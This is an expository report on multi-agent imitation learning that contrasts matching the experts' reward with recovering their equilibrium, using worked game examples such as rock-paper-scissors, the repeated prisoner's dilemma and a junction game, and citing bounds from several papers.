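# Matching expert reward versus recovering the expert equilibrium in multi-agent imitation learning

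## What is being imitated, and what counts as success?

Multi-agent imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses records of several parties interacting to learn to act as they did. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) use route planning as the running example in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. A company is building a new navigation app and has the logs of an older one. The logs show the state of the roads at each moment and the turn the older app recommended to each driver. The company does not know how much each driver cares about saving time, avoiding tolls or not meeting lorries on narrow roads, so it cannot write down a score for a set of routes and optimise it. But it can train the new app to recommend what the old one recommended.

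The copy can be judged by two standards. The company has achieved performance matching if, when every driver follows the new app's advice, they are all as well off as they were under the old app. Now suppose that drivers may ignore the advice, and that none of them could gain by doing so under the old app. If the same is true under the new app, the company has achieved equilibrium recovery. A copy can succeed completely at performance matching and still fail badly at equilibrium recovery. Defining these standards exactly requires some game theory.

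### The game

A Markov game moves through a series of states. At each step, all the players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and their joint action determine each player's reward for that step and the probability of each possible next state. In road traffic, for example, the state is the traffic on every street, an action is a turn, and a driver's reward might be minus the minutes spent. Formally, there are n players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), a reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) for each player i, and a distribution over starting states. By convention, rewards usually lie between −1 and 1.

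In some papers, the game ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon. In others, it runs forever and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. In that case, 1/(1−γ) takes the place of H. Much of the theory starts with two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

A policy πᵢ gives the probability that player i takes each action in each state. The joint policy π consists of all the players' policies, and it is a product policy if the players randomise independently given the state. The value Vᵢ(π) is player i's expected total reward when everyone follows π.

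The occupancy measure records where a joint policy spends its time. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, write it for discounted games as

μ_π(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) for states, and

ρ_π(s, a) = μ_π(s) π(a | s) for states together with joint actions.

A player's value is then a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights:

Vᵢ(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ ρ_π(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).

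This identity makes performance matching possible without any information about the rewards. If two joint policies have the same occupancy measure over states and actions, each player's expected return is the same under both, whatever the reward functions are.

### Equilibrium

If the other players' policies are fixed, they become part of the environment, and player i faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. A best response is a policy that earns i the most reward in that problem. There may be several best responses, but they all earn i the same reward.

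A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the others. A product policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own policy.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the group. Drivers in equilibrium may all sit in the same traffic jam, even though each is on the quickest road available given where the others are. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the equilibrium from the social optimum, which is the policy that serves everyone best if everyone adopts it. The word "expert" is therefore slightly misleading, because experts in a game are players who have no reason to change what they do, whereas an expert in single-player imitation earns close to the maximum.

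Correlated equilibrium does not require players to randomise independently. Suppose two cars approach a crossing where a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green. The light coordinates the drivers' actions, and neither gains by disobeying it, because the driver who sees green does best to go and the driver who sees red does best to stop.

In the general definition, a mediator, such as the light or the navigation app, privately recommends an action to each player. A deviation φᵢ is a rule that takes the state and the recommended action and returns the action player i takes. Obedience is the rule that returns the recommendation unchanged. The mediator's policy is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but many correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

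How a learner should copy the experts depends on whether a mediator coordinates them or they are in a Nash equilibrium. A learner that studied each driver at the crossing separately would conclude that each goes half the time. Its two imitators would then choose independently and collide on a quarter of their approaches. To copy a mediator, the learner has to copy the joint recommendation. If the experts are in a Nash equilibrium, learning each player's policy separately is right, because it guarantees that the result is also a product policy.

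### Ways of copying

The learner observes states and actions but never a reward, neither the experts' nor its own. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), it does not know the transition function or the starting distribution either, though other papers sometimes assume it knows the transitions. Every measure of success defined below contains the values Vᵢ, so the learner cannot compute any of them. It has to reduce some other error that it can estimate from data, and most of the theory concerns when doing so also improves the measure of success.

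Behavioural cloning treats the records as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. If the game has few enough states to list, the solution is a matter of counting. As Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, the cloned policy plays action a in state s with probability N(s, a)/N(s), the share of the recorded visits to s on which the expert chose a. In a state that the records do not contain, it picks among all actions with equal probability, which is a placeholder and not a piece of knowledge. The usual error measure is the largest, over players, of

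E[ ‖πᵢ(· | s) − πᵢᴱ(· | s)‖₁ ],

where πᴱ is the experts' policy and the average runs over the states that the experts visit. What the clone would do anywhere else does not enter.

In occupancy matching, the learner runs its current policy in the game or in a simulator, compares where it ends up with where the experts ended up, and adjusts the policy until ‖ρ_π − ρ_πᴱ‖₁, the total difference between the two occupancy measures, is small. Adversarial methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning do this by alternating between two steps. One searches for a reward function that scores the experts above the imitator, and the other changes the policy to close the difference in score. Once no reward function can separate the imitator from the experts, the occupancy measures agree. The reward functions used in this process need not resemble the experts' actual reward. Occupancy matching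 has an advantage over cloning because it detects drift. When an early mistake carries the imitator into unfamiliar states, its occupancy measure changes, whereas the cloning error does not account for the drift.

A queryable expert is one that the learner can ask what it would do in a state the learner chooses or has just reached. The expert answers with actions, never with rewards. DAgger, a well-known single-player algorithm, works this way: the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the actions it would take there, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) call imitation with such access interactive, and imitation from a fixed dataset non-interactive. They warn that interactive imitation fits fewer real situations, because the expert may not be available to query.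 The navigation company can query the old software on any traffic pattern if it still runs, but otherwise has only the logs.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

"The imitator does as well as the experts" can describe quite different experiments. They differ in who else is playing.

| Situation | Who plays | What it measures for player i |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Everyone is replaced and obeys | Imitators in every seat | Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) |
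| (b) One newcomer among experts | An imitator in seat i, experts in the others | Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, πᴱ₋ᵢ) |
| (c) Everyone is replaced and one participant deviates | A best-responder in seat i, imitators in the others | max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) |

The subscript −i stands for all the players except i. In the first case, every driver in the city switches to the new app and follows it. In the second, one driver uses the new app while the rest stay with the old one. In the third, every driver has switched, and one starts looking for shortcuts. Performance matching concerns the first two cases, and equilibrium recovery concerns the third.

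Matching pennies shows how much the answers can differ. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time and each expects to earn 0. Suppose the experts play this way, but the record of their play is short and contains a few too many heads, so both imitators learn to play heads 60% of the time.

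- With two obedient imitators, the coins match 52% of the time. The first player earns 0.04 and the second loses 0.04. The second is worse off than the expert was by 0.04.
- An imitator that faces a real expert earns exactly 0, because nothing can win or lose on average against a fair coin. It loses nothing.
- If the second player spots the other's bias and always shows tails, it earns 0.20 instead of losing 0.04, a gain of 0.24. The first player could gain 0.16 by always showing heads.

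The same policies show no flaws when tested against experts, but an opponent free to adapt earns six times what it would lose by obeying.

Authors have not always made clear which case they meant. According to Ramponi and colleagues, earlier imitation work on very large populations evaluated a single agent in a population that stays at equilibrium, although in many applications the whole population might adopt the learnt policy. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) consider both the newcomer's question and the equilibrium question in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*. The newcomer's measure is also incomplete in small games, because it counts only the newcomer's loss, and a bad driver can leave the experts around it worse off too.

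### The three gaps

The value gap is the standard measure of performance matching. It takes the case in which everyone obeys and reports the player who loses the most:

ValueGap(π) = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The reward lost by replacing all the experts with imitators can be negative. If the experts' equilibrium is a traffic jam, an inaccurate copy may spread the cars out and leave everybody better off. When a newcomer replaces only one expert, the newcomer's loss cannot be negative, because that expert was already playing a best response to the others and the newcomer can at most equal its reward.

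The Nash gap, also called exploitability, measures equilibrium recovery:

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ max_πᵢ′ [ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The Nash gap is zero exactly when the product policy π is a Nash equilibrium, and a policy with a Nash gap of ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The formula for the gap does not involve the experts. With rewards between −1 and 1, neither the value gap nor the Nash gap can exceed 2H, or 2/(1−γ) in the discounted case, so a gap that grows in proportion to the horizon is about as bad as possible.

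Some papers on two-player zero-sum games define the Nash gap as the sum of the two players' gains from deviating, rather than the maximum. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut and colleagues) defines it as V(μ*, ν) − V(μ, ν*), where V is the first player's value, μ and ν are the two players' policies, and a star marks a best response to the other player's policy. Adding and subtracting V(μ, ν) shows that this equals the sum. In the pennies example the maximum is 0.24 and the sum is 0.40. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits the sum into how far each player's policy falls short of the equilibrium value when the opponent plays its best response. That gives 0.20 for each player, which is a fairer split because the two imitators are equally biased. Viano and colleagues, largely the same group as Freihaut's, use the maximum, as this report does from here on. For two players the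 sum is between one and two times the maximum, so the choice affects constants but not conclusions.

Tang and colleagues work with mediators and correlated equilibria, and for these the natural quantity is regret. The regret of a mediator's policy σ is the most that any player can gain by a deviation while all the others obey:

R(σ) = maxᵢ max_φᵢ [ Vᵢ(σ with deviation φᵢ) − Vᵢ(σ) ].

The regret gap compares the imitator with the experts:

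RegretGap(σ) = R(σ) − R(σᴱ).

Suppose the most any driver could save by disobeying the old app was two minutes, and with the new app it is five. The regret gap is three minutes. Subtracting the experts' regret is useful when they are only roughly in equilibrium, as real experts tend to be, because it avoids counting their faults against the imitator. If the experts are exactly in equilibrium, R(σᴱ) is zero and the regret gap is the imitator's regret. If the players also randomise independently (a product policy) and may deviate in any way, that regret is the Nash gap. This is because a player's own recommendation then carries no information about what the others have been told, so the best deviation is a best response.

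All of these measures are in units of reward. An imitator is "far from equilibrium" when some player could gain a lot by deviating from it, which is different from how much its policy differs from the experts'. Multiplying the stakes in matching pennies by 100 raises the largest gain from deviating from 0.24 to 24 without changing either player's policy. Conversely, policies can differ as much as possible while the largest gain from deviating stays at zero. If the experts all drive on the right and the imitators all drive on the left, each imitator does the opposite of what the experts do, but none would gain by switching sides alone.

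### Some equilibrium, or the experts' own

The left-hand drivers have found an equilibrium, but it is the wrong one if any of them will drive in the experts' country. The Nash gap doesn't capture this problem because its definition doesn't involve the experts. "Recovering an equilibrium" can therefore mean either learning a policy from which nobody gains by deviating or learning the particular equilibrium that the experts were playing.

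Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) studied the second problem in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. They treat a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game, and call two conventions π and π′ incompatible if combining one player's policy from π with the other players' policies from π′ does not give an equilibrium. In one experiment, ten agents learned by trial and error to reach their goals on a small grid of roads. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions, which differed in the side of the road the agents drove on. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with partners from the other convention. Unlike a pure imitator, these agents could see their rewards in simulation, but they could not work out which side to choose from rewards alone. They learned it from a small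 number of observations of the existing group.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, may be a larger instance. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human games, on the version of Diplomacy that has no negotiation. An agent built from human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and DORA underperformed when it played with six agents built from human games. They interpreted this as strong evidence that the game has several equilibria and that self-play found one incompatible with human play. That interpretation is natural, but in a seven-player game nothing guarantees that DORA's training had reached an equilibrium.

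This difficulty does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because every equilibrium has the same value and a player who follows its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least that value against any opponent, including one that follows a different equilibrium. A learner therefore loses nothing by recovering a different equilibrium from the experts'. In games with more players, or with interests that partly coincide, the choice of equilibrium matters when an imitator has to play alongside the experts it learned from.

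## Why can an imitator earn the experts' reward and still be far from equilibrium?

Some imitators learn a different equilibrium from the experts', but many learn none, and this can happen without any sign of it in their reward. There are two separate causes. First, a player in equilibrium is often indifferent between several actions because they earn the same reward, so its reward does not reveal how it has to mix them. Second, an equilibrium includes replies to moves that nobody makes, and a record of what the experts did cannot contain those replies. Copying the experts' actions accurately solves the first problem but not the second. In very large populations, errors also feed back through the population, which adds a further difficulty.

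### Indifference

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a tie. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and expects to earn 0. Suppose the experts play this way, and two imitators have learned to choose rock every time. Every round is a tie, so the imitators earn exactly what the experts earn and the value gap is 0. But either imitator could win every round by switching to paper, so the Nash gap is 1 for a single round and H for a match of H rounds, which is half its largest possible value.

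As in matching pennies, playing one imitator against a real expert would not reveal the fault. The expert plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, so every policy earns 0 on average against it, and a perfect copy scores the same as a player who never plays scissors.

This follows from the indifference principle, a general rule that Bergerault and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If a player's equilibrium policy mixes several actions, all of those actions must earn the same reward against the other players' equilibrium policies. If one of them earned more, the player would do better to choose it every time. So every mixture of these actions also earns the same reward against those policies. The proportions matter because they affect what the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing rock only a third of the time stops the opponent from preferring paper.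 A mistake in the mixture therefore doesn't reduce the player's reward until an opponent exploits it.

An ordinary learner can make this mistake. If a record of 1,000 rounds contains 334 rocks, 333 papers and 333 scissors, a program that always takes the expert's most frequent action will always choose rock. This shortcut is usually harmless in a single-player task, because a good player's most frequent action is usually a good one. Training several imitators and keeping the one that scores best against the experts doesn't prevent the mistake, since they all score 0 on average.

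Copying the proportions removes the problem. A clone that chooses rock 33.4% of the time and the other actions 33.3% each loses, on average, a thousandth of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. The record it copied was unusually even. Each action's share typically differs from a third by about 1.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and by about 0.15 after 100,000. As the record grows, the Nash gap shrinks towards zero.

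The same holds in any state that the experts visit, as Bergerault and colleagues prove. Their argument starts from the definition of the occupancy measure, ρ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). Adding up ρ(s, a) over all the joint actions gives μ(s), the frequency of the state. If that frequency is above zero, dividing by it gives the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / μ(s).

Two policies with the same occupancy measure over states and actions agree in every state they visit. If the experts visit every state, an imitator that matches their occupancy measure exactly reproduces their entire policy, so its Nash gap is zero.

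The match has to include actions as well as states. Rock-paper-scissors has only one state, so every policy has the same state frequencies. Bergerault and colleagues also give a three-state game in which every policy visits every state. In that game, two imitators match the experts' state frequencies exactly but play the wrong pair of actions. They earn −1 per step instead of the experts' average of 2/3, so even performance matching fails, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the reward stays the same and only the Nash gap changes.

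If the experts never visit a state s, then μ(s) is zero, so we can't divide by it. ρ(s, a) is also zero for every action a, whatever the experts would have done in that state.

### Replies to moves that nobody makes

A policy specifies what to do in every state, including states that nobody reaches. What it specifies for unreached states doesn't matter for a single player who follows the rest of the policy, but in a game with several players it can sustain the equilibrium by ensuring that no player would gain by deviating.

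The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose the game runs forever with a discount factor γ of 0.9. We can write it as a Markov game with two states. The game starts in a state of trust and stays there while both players cooperate. Any defection moves it permanently to a state of broken trust. The experts cooperate in the first state and defect in the second.

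If both experts follow this policy, each earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A player who defects against an expert gets 5 in the first round. The expert defects from then on, and the deviator's best response is to defect too, earning 1 per round. The deviator's discounted total is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is less than 30, so neither expert gains by defecting and the pair is in equilibrium.

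The records of these experts contain only cooperation, so a learner might conclude that the policy is to cooperate in both states. Two such imitators, or an imitator and a real expert, behave exactly as the experts did and also earn 30 each. But a player who defects against this imitator gets 5 in every round, which is worth 50, while the imitator keeps cooperating and earns 0. The Nash gap is therefore 50 − 30 = 20.

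"Always cooperate" is only one way to fill in the missing state. Suppose instead that the imitator cooperates with probability q after trust has broken down. A player who defects forever then expects 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q in every round after the first, and earns in total

5 + 9(1 + 4q) = 14 + 36q.

This exceeds 30 when q is above 4/9. The Nash gap is therefore zero for any q up to 4/9 and 36q − 16 above that. A clone that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in unrecorded states has q = 1/2 and a Nash gap of 2. All of these imitators fit the records perfectly and earn 30, but their Nash gaps range from 0 to 20.

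The example also shows that an imitator need not copy the experts' threat exactly. One that forgives a defection in a fifth of the later rounds still deters it. The punishment only has to be severe enough, but the records contain no examples of it. "Always cooperate" is a realistic guess, because a neural network trained only on states labelled "cooperate" is likely to output "cooperate" in a new state too.

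If a threat works, the experts never have to carry it out. The more effective their threats are, the less evidence their demonstrations contain of what stops them from deviating.

### Splitting the gain from deviating into three parts

Tang and colleagues give a general account of both examples. As before, σ is the imitator's policy, σᴱ is the experts', and φᵢ is a deviation by player i. Write Vᵢ(σ, φᵢ) for what player i earns by deviating in this way while everyone else follows σ. Adding and subtracting two values for the experts splits the gain from deviating, Vᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(σ), into the sum of three terms:

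- the value gap under the deviation, Vᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(σᴱ, φᵢ)
- the experts' regret under the deviation, Vᵢ(σᴱ, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(σᴱ)
- the ordinary value gap, Vᵢ(σᴱ) − Vᵢ(σ).

The value gap under the deviation is how much more the deviator earns among imitators than it would earn with the same deviation among experts. The experts' regret is how much the deviator would gain by deviating among the experts.

| Deviation | Value gap under the deviation | Experts' regret under the deviation | Ordinary value gap | Total gain |
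|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper, against an imitator that always chooses rock | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Always defect, against an imitator that always cooperates | 50 − 14 = 36 | 14 − 30 = −16 | 30 − 30 = 0 | 20 |

The learner can control the ordinary value gap because it depends only on what happens when everyone obeys, which the records show. The learner can't control the experts' regret but doesn't need to, because if the experts are in equilibrium, none of them can gain by deviating, so their regret is zero or negative.

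The value gap under the deviation depends on how the imitators behave in the states the deviator leads them to. In a two-player zero-sum game, Freihaut and colleagues bound this gap by the imitator's error in copying the expert, summed over the states a deviator would visit when playing against the expert. Behavioural cloning reduces the same kind of error, but only on average over the states the experts visit, so a small cloning error does not guarantee a small value gap when a deviation leads to other states.

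For the navigation company, this term compares the routes the new app gives all the other drivers with the routes the old app would have given them, after one driver has ignored the recommended route and changed the traffic. If no driver in the logs ever ignored the route in this way, the logs do not show which routes the old app would have given the others.

Negative values of the experts' regret leave room for error. Defecting against the experts lowers a player's payoff by 16, which is where the 16 in 36q − 16 comes from, so an imitator can be somewhat too lenient before defecting becomes worthwhile. Rock-paper-scissors leaves no such room. The experts' opponent earns the same from all three actions and loses nothing by switching to paper, so any departure from equal proportions gives someone a gain. Small errors in visited states therefore matter when players are indifferent. Large errors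 can also occur in unvisited states, because the demonstrations don't show what the experts would do there.

The three terms also give a bound. Taking the largest value of each over all players and deviations, and subtracting the experts' own regret R(σᴱ), yields

RegretGap(σ) ≤ maxᵢ max_φᵢ [ Vᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Vᵢ(σᴱ, φᵢ) ] + ValueGap(σ).

Performance matching controls only the last term. The bound can be loose because it ignores the cushion. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the bound is 36 but the true regret gap is 20.

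This problem does not arise with a single player. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap then equals the value gap, provided the player may deviate in any way. The best deviation from any policy is to play the optimal policy π*, which earns the same regardless of the policy it replaces. The imitator's regret is V(π*) − V(σ) and the expert's is V(π*) − V(σᴱ), so their difference is V(σᴱ) − V(σ), the value gap. With more players, a deviator's earnings also depend on what the other players do, and they still follow σ.

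A single-player imitator can also end up in unfamiliar states, but it does so through its own mistakes, which become rarer as it learns to copy the expert more accurately. In a game, another player who deviates can move even a perfect imitator into an unfamiliar state in a single step.

### Identical behaviour and a regret gap that grows with the horizon

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 gives a game in which the imitator's occupancy measure equals the experts' for every state and joint action, yet the regret gap is H − 2. The largest possible gap is also of order H.

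The game has two players, each with actions a₁, a₂ and a₃. Both players receive the same reward, which depends only on the state. In a joint action such as a₂a₁, player 1 chooses a₂ and player 2 chooses a₁.

Play begins in s₀ and continues along one of two tracks. The states on the lower track, s₂, s₄ and so on, pay nothing. The states on the upper track, s₃, s₅ and so on, pay 1 each. The way from s₀ to the upper track leads through a junction, s₁, which pays nothing itself. Two choices matter:

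1. In s₀, the joint action a₂a₁ leads to the junction, while a₁a₁ leads to the lower track.
2. In s₁, the joint action a₂a₁ leads to the upper track, while a₃a₃ leads to the lower track.

Once the players are on a track, their actions have no further effect.

The experts play a₁a₁ in s₀ and would play a₃a₃ in s₁. They go straight to the lower track and earn 0. They are in equilibrium because neither can do better alone. Player 1 could reach the junction by playing a₂ in s₀, but player 2 would then play a₃, and no action by player 1 leads to the upper track when player 2 plays a₃. Player 2 cannot reach the junction while player 1 plays a₁.

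The imitators play the same actions as the experts in every state except the junction, where they play a₁a₁ instead of a₃a₃. Since neither pair reaches the junction, both visit s₀, s₂, s₄ and the rest of the lower track equally often and take the same actions there. Their occupancy measures are therefore equal, so the value gap is zero for any reward function.

Suppose player 1 deviates by playing a₂ in both s₀ and s₁. In s₀, player 2 obeys and plays a₁, so the joint action a₂a₁ moves the game to the junction, s₁. There the imitator has player 2 play a₁ again, and a₂a₁ moves the game to the upper track, where player 1 collects 1 in each of the remaining H − 2 steps. Among the experts, the same deviation would have led to the lower track and earned nothing. The experts' regret is zero and the imitators' is H − 2, all of it from the value gap under the deviation. In a game of 100 steps, player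 1 can gain 98 by disobeying an imitator whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the experts' when everyone obeys.

Tang and colleagues choose a₁a₁ at the junction to make the outcome as bad as possible. Even if the imitators instead choose evenly among the three actions there, player 2 plays a₁ a third of the time, and player 1 can expect to gain at least (H − 2)/3, which also grows in proportion to the horizon.

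The deviation hurts nobody, because the players share their rewards. When player 1 goes from 0 to H − 2, player 2 does too. The experts were stuck in a poor equilibrium because reaching the upper track required both of them to plan differently. The imitator's mistake at the junction lets one player get both out of that equilibrium. A driver who ignores the app and clears a traffic jam for everyone would produce the same kind of regret gap. So the theorem shows that perfect imitation can leave a very large incentive to disobey, but its game doesn't show that disobeying harms others. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the deviator gets 50 and the player who keeps cooperating gets 0.

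The game is also limited because a learner that knew the transitions could avoid the failure, as Freihaut and colleagues point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. It could work out that if both players are set to choose a₃ at the junction, the game returns to the lower track, which the records cover, even if one player deviates. Choosing a₃ there would give the learner a Nash gap of zero, even though it had never seen the experts at the junction.

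To remove this way out, Freihaut and colleagues construct a two-player zero-sum game, where any gain for the deviator is a loss for the other player. It too has a junction that the experts never visit, but here each pair of actions leads to a different state that the experts have also never visited. Player 1 loses in some of these states, player 2 loses in others, and neither loses in the rest. Even an imitator that knows all the transitions can't tell which states are safe, because it doesn't know the rewards and has no familiar path to return to.

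In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues combine the two causes in a zero-sum game with three states. Player 2 alone decides whether the game moves from the start to a harmless state or to a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. An expert playing as player 2 never chooses matching pennies, so the records do not show how player 1 would mix heads and tails there.

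Suppose, for illustration, that in this state a match earns player 1 one point and a mismatch loses it half a point. If player 1 mixes evenly, it expects to gain a quarter of a point per round, so player 2 is better off staying away. An imitator that always shows heads there loses half a point per round to an opponent who enters and always shows tails. Against the expert, the same opponent would have lost a quarter of a point per round. Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation irrational because it would fail against a player in equilibrium, but it works against the imitator. Knowing how the experts respond to moves that might tempt a sensible opponent is therefore not enough.

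### Why more data of the same kind does not help

With a longer record, the rock-paper-scissors clone gets closer to playing each move equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, every recorded game is the same, so a longer record adds nothing. Tang and colleagues observe that even infinitely many samples of equilibrium play may not show the learner what the experts would do in states they do not visit. When the data lack this information, changing the learning method alone does not solve the problem.

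"Always cooperate" is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but a learner that knows the experts are in equilibrium still can't rule it out, because it sees no rewards and so doesn't know that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Consider a second game with the same two actions and the same two states. Mutual cooperation again gives each player 3, but defecting against a cooperator gives only 2, cooperating against a defector gives 0, and mutual defection gives each player 5. In this game, two experts who always cooperate, even after a defection, are in equilibrium, because against such a partner cooperating earns 3 per round and defecting earns 2. Their records are identical to those of the experts in the prisoner's dilemma.

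The learner has to choose one probability q of cooperating after a defection, with no information about which game it is in. In the prisoner's dilemma, q must be at most 4/9. In the second game, a player who defects forever earns 2 in the first round and then 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q per round, for a total of 47 − 27q. To keep this total from exceeding 30, q must be at least 17/27, or about 0.63, so no single q works for both games. An imitator that answers a defection with permanent defection, as the first pair of experts would, has a Nash gap of 17 in the second game. More records would not help, because both pairs of experts produce the same ones. Freihaut and colleagues use arguments of this type to prove lower bounds that hold for every algorithm.

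Letting the learner practise in the game, as occupancy matching does, doesn't help either. If two imitators always cooperate, their states and actions match the experts', so there is nothing to correct. The learner could defect on purpose to reach the state of broken trust, but it would have no expert behaviour to compare itself with there. Different information would help, such as records of games in which somebody defected, or answers from an expert about what to do after a defection.

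Perfect copying of recorded play does guarantee a self-confirming equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but the reverse does not hold. *Self-confirming Games* (2017) notes that this is because the definition does not restrict beliefs about what would happen off the path of play.

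Two imitators that always cooperate fit this definition if each believes that the other would punish a defection. Cooperating is then the best choice, and as long as both cooperate, neither sees anything to contradict its belief. The same is true whenever the experts are in Nash equilibrium and the imitators match them exactly in every visited state. If each participant believes that the others would respond to a deviation as the experts would have, it has no reason to deviate. Drivers who switch to the new app may therefore keep obeying it for years because they assume it works like the old one. This lasts until one of them tries something else and does not get the expected response.

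## What does each guarantee promise, and does one imply the other?

A small imitation error guarantees a small value gap in every game, but it doesn't always guarantee a small Nash gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two imitators that always cooperate reproduce every recorded action, yet a player who deviates can still gain 20 points. According to Viano and colleagues, the consensus in the field is that learning an approximate equilibrium from expert data is significantly harder than matching the experts' reward.

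### Why reward is the easier target

The value gap depends only on what happens when everyone obeys, so the whole group can be treated as a single agent whose action is the joint action. Tang and colleagues use this to extend single-player results to games. They apply the single-player bound to this agent once for each player, using that player's reward function.

The bound for cloning comes from the performance difference lemma. Suppose the experts play the first few steps of a game and the imitators then take over. Moving the handover one step later changes who acts at that step and nothing else. Adding up these changes, from imitators throughout to experts throughout, gives player i's loss:

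Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) = Σₕ E[ Σₐ (πᴱ(a | s) − π(a | s)) Qᵢ,ₕ(s, a) ].

Here s is the state the experts have reached at step h, and a is a joint action. Qᵢ,ₕ(s, a) is player i's expected total reward from step h onwards if the group plays a in s and the imitators play the remaining steps.

With rewards between −1 and 1, Q lies between −H and H, so each step contributes at most H times the difference between the two policies. If that difference averages ε over the states the experts visit, the H steps together contribute at most

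ValueGap(π) ≤ εH².

This is Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.6, up to a constant. One factor of H is the number of opportunities to make a mistake, and the other is the largest loss a single mistake can cause.

Losses of this order do occur. Suppose the experts earn 1 at every step of a 100-step game, and a single wrong action reduces the reward to −1 from then on. An imitator that picks a wrong action with probability 0.005 at each step has a cloning error of 0.01, because it gives the right action 0.005 too little probability and a wrong one 0.005 too much. It has a 39% chance of making a mistake at some point in the game, and it earns 57 on average instead of 100, a loss of 43 where the bound allows 100.

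Occupancy matching has a better bound and a shorter proof. An adversarial method searches for the reward function that creates the largest gap between the experts and the imitators. If that gap is at most εH and the search includes the players' true reward functions, then the value gap under the true rewards is also at most εH. This is Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.7, where ε is the moment-matching error.

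An ε of 0.01 is harder to reach for occupancy error than for cloning error. The imitator in the example has a cloning error of only 0.01, but it spends 22% of its steps doing something the experts never do, so its occupancy measure differs from theirs by 0.43. Multiplying 0.43 by the horizon gives exactly the 43 points it loses. A learner with an occupancy error of 0.01 has removed most of this drift, which it can do because it practises in the game or a simulator.

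For discounted games with n players, Bergerault and colleagues give the bounds nε/(1−γ)² for cloning and ε/(1−γ) for occupancy matching. In the cloning bound, ε is the largest error of any single player, and n appears because the players' errors can add up in the joint action.

| Error of 0.01 in | Bound on the value gap | Bound for a horizon of 100 | Largest possible value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
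| Cloning the joint policy | εH² | 100 | 200 |
| Matching the occupancy measure | εH | 1 | 200 |
| Cloning each of two players, γ = 0.99 | nε/(1−γ)² | 200 | 200 |

For two separately cloned players, the bound is no tighter than the one that holds for any policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, each player's cloning error would have to be below 0.00005. Still, all three bounds shrink to zero as the error does. The Nash gap has no such bound. In the junction game from Tang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, both kinds of error are zero, yet one player can gain 98 points in 100 steps by deviating.

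### Long games and the number of demonstrations

The factor H² long served as an argument against cloning and in favour of methods that practise in the game or query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning often does much better than this factor suggests. They train the clone by minimising the logarithmic loss, the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded actions. This is equivalent to choosing the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

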